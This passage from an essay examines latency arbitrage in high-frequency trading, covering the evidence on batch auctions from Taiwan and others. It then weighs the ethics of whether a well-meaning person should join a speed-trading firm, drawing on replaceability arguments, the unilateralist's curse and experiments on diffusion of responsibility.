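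XTX Markets, a large London trading firm, is the best-known exception. According to the letter from Citadel Securities, XTX urged the SEC to allow asymmetric delays. XTX and the Chicago Trading Company also sent two of the three comments supporting such a delay for gold and silver futures, while seven commenters opposed it. The Chicago exchange's plan had two supporters, including the Chicago Trading Company, and nine opponents.

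XTX is therefore a successful firm that has argued against the speed race, but it did not win that race and then try to end it. It built its business more on forecasting prices than on having the fastest links. Such a firm loses money whenever a faster rival reaches its out-of-date quotes, so an asymmetric delay would have made it richer. Citadel Securities emphasized this, writing that support came "almost exclusively from a small subset of traders" who hoped to exploit the delay. Citadel Securities handled about 21% of American share trading at the time and had its own reasons to prefer the existing rules.

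Each firm's position seems to follow from how it makes money. XTX's arguments could still be right, but this pattern suggests that a reformer inside a trading firm will get furthest if the firm would profit from the reform.

### Taiwan's move away from batch auctions

Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long used batch auctions, went in the opposite direction. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) finds that the market generally worked better as a result. On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading, which Taipei Times (2020) described as the end of a decade-long process.

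Mala relies on a favourable report from Citadel Securities, *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), but some of its findings are weaker than they sound. Because the auctions had no published spread, the report used the size of price movements over two minutes instead. Those movements shrank by 5.5% in Taiwan. The 18% fall in volatility comes from assuming that they would otherwise have grown by 12.5%, as they did in Hong Kong.

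The report also says that the switch increased trading by 15%, which is the difference between the growth in trading in Taiwan (95%) and Hong Kong (80%). But if trading in Taiwan would otherwise have grown by 80%, the switch increased it by only about 8%.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021), an independent study, finds that the switch made trading more expensive. It compares shares in 100 of Taiwan's largest companies with similar Korean shares, using three months before the switch and three months after it. It leaves out February to April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting markets.

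They split the cost of trading into two parts. The first is how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. It should rise if faster traders are reaching the market maker's quotes before it can change them, and it rose by 36%. The second covers the market maker's remaining costs and its profit. It fell by 11%, perhaps because market makers could now adjust their holdings at any moment. Overall, investors paid about 5% more to trade, and volatility rose by 5%.

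The 36% figure is better evidence than the 5%. Before the switch, the first part of the cost averaged 0.047% of the price and the second 0.177%. Raising the first by 36% and cutting the second by 11% would leave the total slightly lower. The estimates come from separate calculations and needn't add up exactly, but the true effect on investors' costs could easily be close to zero. Indriawan and colleagues found no change for the least traded third of the shares.

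The two sides also disagree about whether more shares were on offer after the switch. Citadel Securities counted shares at the five best prices and found that the number more than doubled. Indriawan and colleagues counted only shares at the best price and found about 3% fewer, though the statistical evidence for that drop was weak. Both could be right if market makers offered more shares at slightly worse prices.

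Taiwan's experience therefore supports the claim that batch auctions protect market makers, but not the hope that investors would save much. Its auctions were also far longer than needed to cancel out a lead of a few microseconds. According to HackerNoon's *The Fatal Flaw in High-Frequency Trading No One's Talking About*, Zhang and Ibikunle found that auctions lasting less than a second reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders but widened spreads relative to the price. *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation* (Ge and Yang, 2025) finds in a theoretical model that batch auctions make shares easier to trade but increase volatility.

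Exchanges may therefore have honest doubts about batch auctions as well as a financial interest in speed. Trading volume rose by 6% in the Korean comparison, which gives exchanges that charge per trade another reason to prefer continuous trading. *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* argues that only careful experiments can show why batch auctions haven't caught on and what academic research may be missing.

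### Whether reform needs insiders

Academics published the most thorough proposal and urged regulators to consider it. The count of races in London depended on a regulator's legal powers, but neither the proposal nor the count required anyone to compete in a race.

Inside knowledge did help, though. John Shim, who co-wrote both the original proposal and the later study of exchanges, had worked for the high-frequency firm Jump Trading from 2006 to 2011. IEX's founders had seen offers disappear from their screens while working at the bank. But Shim became a researcher and IEX's founders started an exchange, so none of them pressed for reform from a senior job at a high-frequency firm.

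Reformers also lacked a regulator willing to impose a change. In 2014 the head of the SEC, Mary Jo White, said she was wary of prescribing a trading speed but open to solutions that exchanges chose, including batch auctions. That left the decision to the exchanges, which had the least reason to act if Budish and colleagues are right.

The more a firm earns from speed, the more it stands to lose from reform. In the example with six fast firms, the firms receive at least $70 million of the $100 million prize, before paying for their own equipment. A microwave link to Chicago would lose much of its value if New York adopted batch auctions. If the trader at the bank takes microseconds off that link, her employer would lose more from reform, and she probably would too if she shares in the profits. She would have less of a conflict of interest at a firm that relies on forecasts, or at an exchange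 that earns little from selling speed.

She might still hope to learn the business, leave and campaign for better rules. On the high estimates in *When it matters who wins*, a recruit adds roughly $1 million to $2 million a year to the cost of the race, so five years would add $5 million to $10 million. Ending latency arbitrage in shares worldwide would be worth at most about $100 billion in today's money. To make up for her five years, she would have to raise the chance of that by at least one in 20,000, and perhaps one in 10,000.

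Someone who went on to run an exchange or advise a regulator could plausibly change the industry's rules, but an engineer who stayed at her firm probably couldn't if her contract stopped her from discussing its methods.

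## When every entrant makes the same argument

The trader at the bank thinks she would do less harm than whoever else the high-frequency firm might hire, but the other candidates may think the same about her. In 2016, some MPs wanted Britain to stop selling arms to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that other Western countries would supply the arms with "nothing like the same compunctions" (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*). A minister in any of those countries could have said the same about Britain.

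*If you want to do the most good*, an essay on an Oxford University ethics blog, objects that the argument has no moral limit. The essay responds to the philosopher William MacAskill, who led 80,000 Hours at the time and had used the argument to defend working on Wall Street. A drug dealer could use it too, if someone equally capable wants his job and he thinks he is kinder than that person. MacAskill had excluded "reprehensible" careers, partly because a morally sensitive person couldn't bring herself to pursue one. The essay replies that most people who harm others think of themselves as good.

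People who use the argument may be wrong about themselves. But even if they are right, too many of them may act on it.

### Four firms that mean well

Suppose Ash and Birch compete for a $10 million prize in the lottery contest. Each firm also pays $250,000 a year for equipment, and outsiders lose $6 million whenever Ash or Birch wins. Four equally efficient firms, Cedar, Elm, Hazel and Oak, are thinking of joining. Each is sure that it would do no harm and that the other three are as bad as Ash and Birch.

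The table adds the harm to outsiders to what all the firms spend.

| New firms | Spending by all firms | Total cost if the new firms are harmless | Total cost if they are as harmful as Ash and Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.50 million | $11.50 million | $11.50 million |
| 1 | $7.42 million | $11.42 million | $13.42 million |
| 2 | $8.50 million | $11.50 million | $14.50 million |
| 3 | $9.25 million | $11.65 million | $15.25 million |
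| 4 | $9.83 million | $11.83 million | $15.83 million |

If Cedar joins alone and really is harmless, the total cost falls by about $80,000. But if all four join, the total is $330,000 higher than if none had, even though each was right that it was harmless. The later firms take some of their wins from other harmless firms, and each pays for its own effort and equipment. None has a financial reason to leave, since each still makes about $28,000 a year.

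Cedar would still join if it knew the other three entrants were coming. It thinks they are as harmful as Ash and Birch, so it would expect to take wins from five bad firms instead of two. By its own calculation, joining would do about $420,000 of good instead of $80,000. If all four entrants are wrong about themselves, they would make things $4.3 million worse.

If each win by Ash or Birch instead cost outsiders $10 million, four harmless new firms would improve matters by $2.3 million, compared with $1.4 million for one. In latency arbitrage, however, one winner does about as much harm as another, so even the first new firm makes things worse unless it does enough good with its winnings.

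When more firms enter, they also have less total profit to donate. Suppose each new firm gives away half its profit, and a donated dollar does 80 times as much good as one the firm keeps. If only Cedar entered, it would give away $430,000, and the benefit would far exceed the $1.9 million it adds to spending. If all four entered, they would give away only $56,000 in total, just enough to make up for the $4.3 million they add. A salaried trader's donations are safer, because extra recruits probably reduce her pay much more slowly than extra firms reduce each other's profits.

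### The most optimistic people join

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want to do good and can each take some step alone. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the 1850s, but only one had to do it for rabbits to become a national pest. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some, thinking a few would do little harm. The *unilateralist's curse* is that if everybody acts on their own judgement, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for the whole group.

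Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step does harm. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. One person wrongly concludes that the step is good with probability 1 − F(−V). At least one of N people does so with probability

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose ten people are considering jobs in trading in order to do good, and each would do $1 million more harm than good. Their estimates are right on average, but the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1 million. Each person then has a 16% chance of deciding to join. The chance that at least one joins is 82%, compared with about 50% if only four people were considering it.

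Those who join expect to do about $500,000 of good each, because only people who greatly overestimate their impact take the jobs. Their sincerity is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Here they are probably more often optimistic, since a high salary gives people a reason to conclude that they should take the job. If the salary raises everyone's estimate by $500,000, about three of the ten join on average instead of 1.6.

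They also assume that the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, which fits less well here because the argument for joining is that some people would do less harm than others. One of the ten may be an exception, but she would still have to estimate how much less harm she would do, and she could easily get that wrong too.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people require a higher expected benefit before acting alone. Suppose the true value is as likely to be good as bad, and that both it and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of $1 million. Someone in a group of two should then act only if she expects at least $540,000 of good, and someone in a group of four only if she expects about $1 million. The group could also vote. In the example with ten people, a majority would wrongly favour joining only about once in 500 votes.

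The higher thresholds suit a step that only one person needs to take, such as releasing rabbits. One trader's decision doesn't determine what the others do, so she needn't raise her standard just because nine more people are considering similar jobs. But if eight of them have looked into it carefully and decided against taking one, she should doubt her own estimate.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly favour more conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that we may remember the successes of independent action better than its failures, and that past societies may have discouraged it too much.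 Few institutions discourage people from taking well-paid jobs in finance, so we can learn little about the trader's choice from examples like Ellsberg's.

### Whether staying out together would help

The four firms could agree that only one of them will join. They wouldn't need Ash and Birch to cooperate, but the agreement would work only if no one else joined in place of the three that stayed out.

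In the example, up to six firms can cover their costs. If the four harmless firms stay out, four firms that care only about profit may take their places, which would bring the total cost to $15.83 million. If the harmless firms join, the total will be $11.83 million. They therefore add $330,000 of harm by joining if the places would otherwise have stayed empty, but prevent $4 million of harm if the profit-seeking firms would have filled them.

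Agreements among careful people generally don't restrain anyone who ignores them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth will go ahead whatever the result. The four can refuse to give the fifth a vote, but they can't stop the fifth by holding back.

The reply that worse actors won't hold back is therefore good when such actors are waiting to enter. An engineer who turns down a trading job probably prevents only part of the work, since others would have done half to three-quarters of what an ordinary recruit does anyway. But the $4 million gain comes entirely from the difference in harm between the two groups, and that difference would be almost nothing in latency arbitrage.

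It also matters who would otherwise take the place. If Cedar joins because Elm would if it didn't, and Elm joins because Cedar would, each is using the other as an excuse, and an agreement between them could keep the place empty.

### Experiments on the excuse

The mouse experiment that Dewatripont and Tirole describe comes from Falk and colleagues. They offered 252 people in Bonn €10 each to let a mouse die. Of the 124 who decided alone, each about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice would die if anyone took it, and 58.6% did. Every group included at least one such person, so every mouse in the group condition died. (A laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice in the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

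In a second experiment, people could take €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% took the money. In groups of eight, where the whole group's donation was lost if even one person took the money, 58.3% did. When the same groups decided again, about 71% took it, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed.

People took the money more often if they thought that refusing was unlikely to make a difference. Uninvolved observers gave similar estimates of that likelihood, so participants don't seem to have lowered theirs to justify taking the money. They actually overestimated their influence. With 41.7% of people refusing, the chance that all seven others in a group would refuse was only 0.22%. If people in groups had taken the money only as often as people deciding alone, the chance would still have been 3%. So even if nobody had used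 the excuse that refusing would make no difference, enough people would have taken the money to make it mostly true.

When people took turns and could see earlier choices, about 95% took the money once somebody else had. But about 18% of those who thought they had no chance of changing the outcome refused the money anyway.

Bartling and Özdemir are more hopeful. In *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) summarised a large experiment in which the possibility that someone else would act instead had no general effect on behaviour. People ignored it when a clear social norm condemned the act. After a series of experiments, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) said only, in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

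*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports an experiment in which a norm did little to limit harmful trade. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The first trades earned the buyer and seller more than €1.50 between them, but the last earned them only €0.20. The researchers varied how much each person could trade, with 100 people in each version.

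| Most that one person could trade | Could others make up for someone who refused? | People who tried to trade for tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | No | 16% |
| 3 units | No | 32% |
| 15 units, the whole market | Yes | 83% |

Most people took part in the trading in the third version, although a few unscrupulous traders could have produced a lot of it on their own. The result was the same in groups of people with similar moral views. In a further test, people who learned that many traders had been active in an earlier session traded more.

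Across all the experiments, 82% of participants still thought it inappropriate to take €1 instead of giving €1.50 to the charity. People considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, though slightly more acceptable than taking money in a private decision. The norm may have been less clear in a market, which would help reconcile this result with Bartling and Özdemir's.

Repetition can also make people act less morally. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir showed that repetition explained an apparent effect of markets in an earlier experiment. But Ziegler and colleagues gave all three markets the same number of rounds, so repetition can't account for the jump to 83%.

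Latency arbitrage most resembles the third market, because any fast firm can take an outdated offer and another firm is usually microseconds behind. A norm against racing would probably not last long there, even if most traders agreed with it. The experiments are weaker evidence about someone who joins to do good, because participants kept the money and could not make a trade less harmful by being the ones who made it.

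### Whether a less harmful entrant may join

Joining can improve the outcome and still be wrong. If a surgeon kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others, four more people survive, but almost everyone thinks the surgeon acted wrongly. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar distinction in a comment on *If you want to do the most good*. He argues that a hitman violates someone's rights, and that this isn't excused by the fact that another hitman would have done it. Most traders who obey the law violate nobody's rights, so Chappell thinks it reasonable for them to consider what would have happened without them. The essay's author replies that if ten hitmen each gave the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own, they would all still be doing something terrible.

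*Categorical zero sum prohibition* (Sitaker, 2019) takes a stricter view, arguing that both utilitarian and Kantian ethics forbid negative-sum work. His utilitarian example is a thief who beats an old woman to steal her money. The thief's gain cancels her loss, but her injury remains, so anyone who counts the two people equally must object. Sitaker accepts that a utilitarian could defend the theft if the thief would benefit more from the money than the woman would, for example because he is poorer. That exception covers a trader who gives her winnings to very poor people.

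The Kantian argument is that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow, and the thief can't want his victim to rob him back. Sitaker notes in the essay that this passage needs reworking. The Kantian test is also hard to apply to the trader, because the answer depends on how she words her rule. "Join whenever you think you are better than the people already there" would bring in all four firms from the table. "Join only if someone worse would take the place" would not bring in all four, but to follow it she would have to know whether anyone worse was waiting.

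Sitaker credits high-frequency trading with much narrower spreads and doesn't condemn it as a whole. But his description of computer security fits the race for speed. Attackers and defenders have to keep matching each other's efforts, which uses up time that people could have spent on music or raising children. He writes that neither side can cut back alone but a person can find a new job, and he himself stopped looking for security holes.

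80,000 Hours advises against taking a job that directly causes serious harm, even if it seems to do more good overall. People tend to overestimate the benefits, especially when they stand to gain, and there is often a harmless job that is nearly as good. The advice allows exceptions when the benefits are roughly 100 times the harm. Below that, the answer depends on whether the job uses harm as a means, whether the people who lose have consented, and whether it is exploitative or unjust. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough.

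On the high estimates of harm in *When it matters who wins*, a speed trader who gives half her pay to the malaria charity does 20 to 40 times as much good as harm, so she has to pass these tests. The market maker's loss is hard to call a side effect, because her firm's profit comes from it. But a poker player's winnings also come from the other players' losses, and they agreed to play, which is why 80,000 Hours compares hedge funds that profit from frequent traders to poker. Ordinary investors who pay a wider spread have hardly consented, and neither have people who would have benefited from an engineer's work elsewhere, but their losses are side effects, and her donations do far more than five times as much good as harm. She seems to pass, but a trader who kept all her pay would fail if her work did more harm than good.

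80,000 Hours is also cautious about entering a harmful industry to reform it. Working on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions might be justified, particularly in a job that doesn't involve hurting the animals directly. To do 100 times as much good as harm, a trader who spent five years in the race before campaigning against it would have to raise the chance of ending latency arbitrage by at least one in 200, and perhaps one in 100, which is more influence than all but a few engineers could expect to have.

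*The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading* (Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet, 2016) gives a fuller version of the poker argument. It defines a game as fair if everyone who knew the rules would choose to play. Bluffing is fair because the rules of poker allow it and people still want to play, but using a marked deck is unfair because nobody would knowingly join unless they could read the marks. Slower traders know that fast firms exist and still trade every day, which Cooper and colleagues take as strong evidence that these traders accept the market's rules.

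The article mainly defends misleading orders rather than speed, but a speed advantage seems to pass the same test. Market makers know that the fastest message wins, and they can buy faster links themselves. Ordinary investors are in a weaker position, because someone saving for a pension can't easily avoid the stock market. She still invests, which shows that she prefers a market with speed races to no market, but she might well prefer one without them.

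The players' consent doesn't make a game worthwhile either. Poker players usually enjoy poker, whereas the race to trade faster uses up engineers and equipment that could have benefited people who never trade. Cooper and colleagues agree that regulators should judge trading by the welfare of society as a whole. They expect competition between trading programs to make markets better in the long run, but admit there isn't enough evidence to be sure.

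On their view, the trader could take the job and keep her salary without treating anyone unfairly, even if she made the race slightly more wasteful. The same would be true of a thousand others like her. But they couldn't all claim to improve the outcome, because new entrants would increasingly be competing with people who had joined for the same reason.
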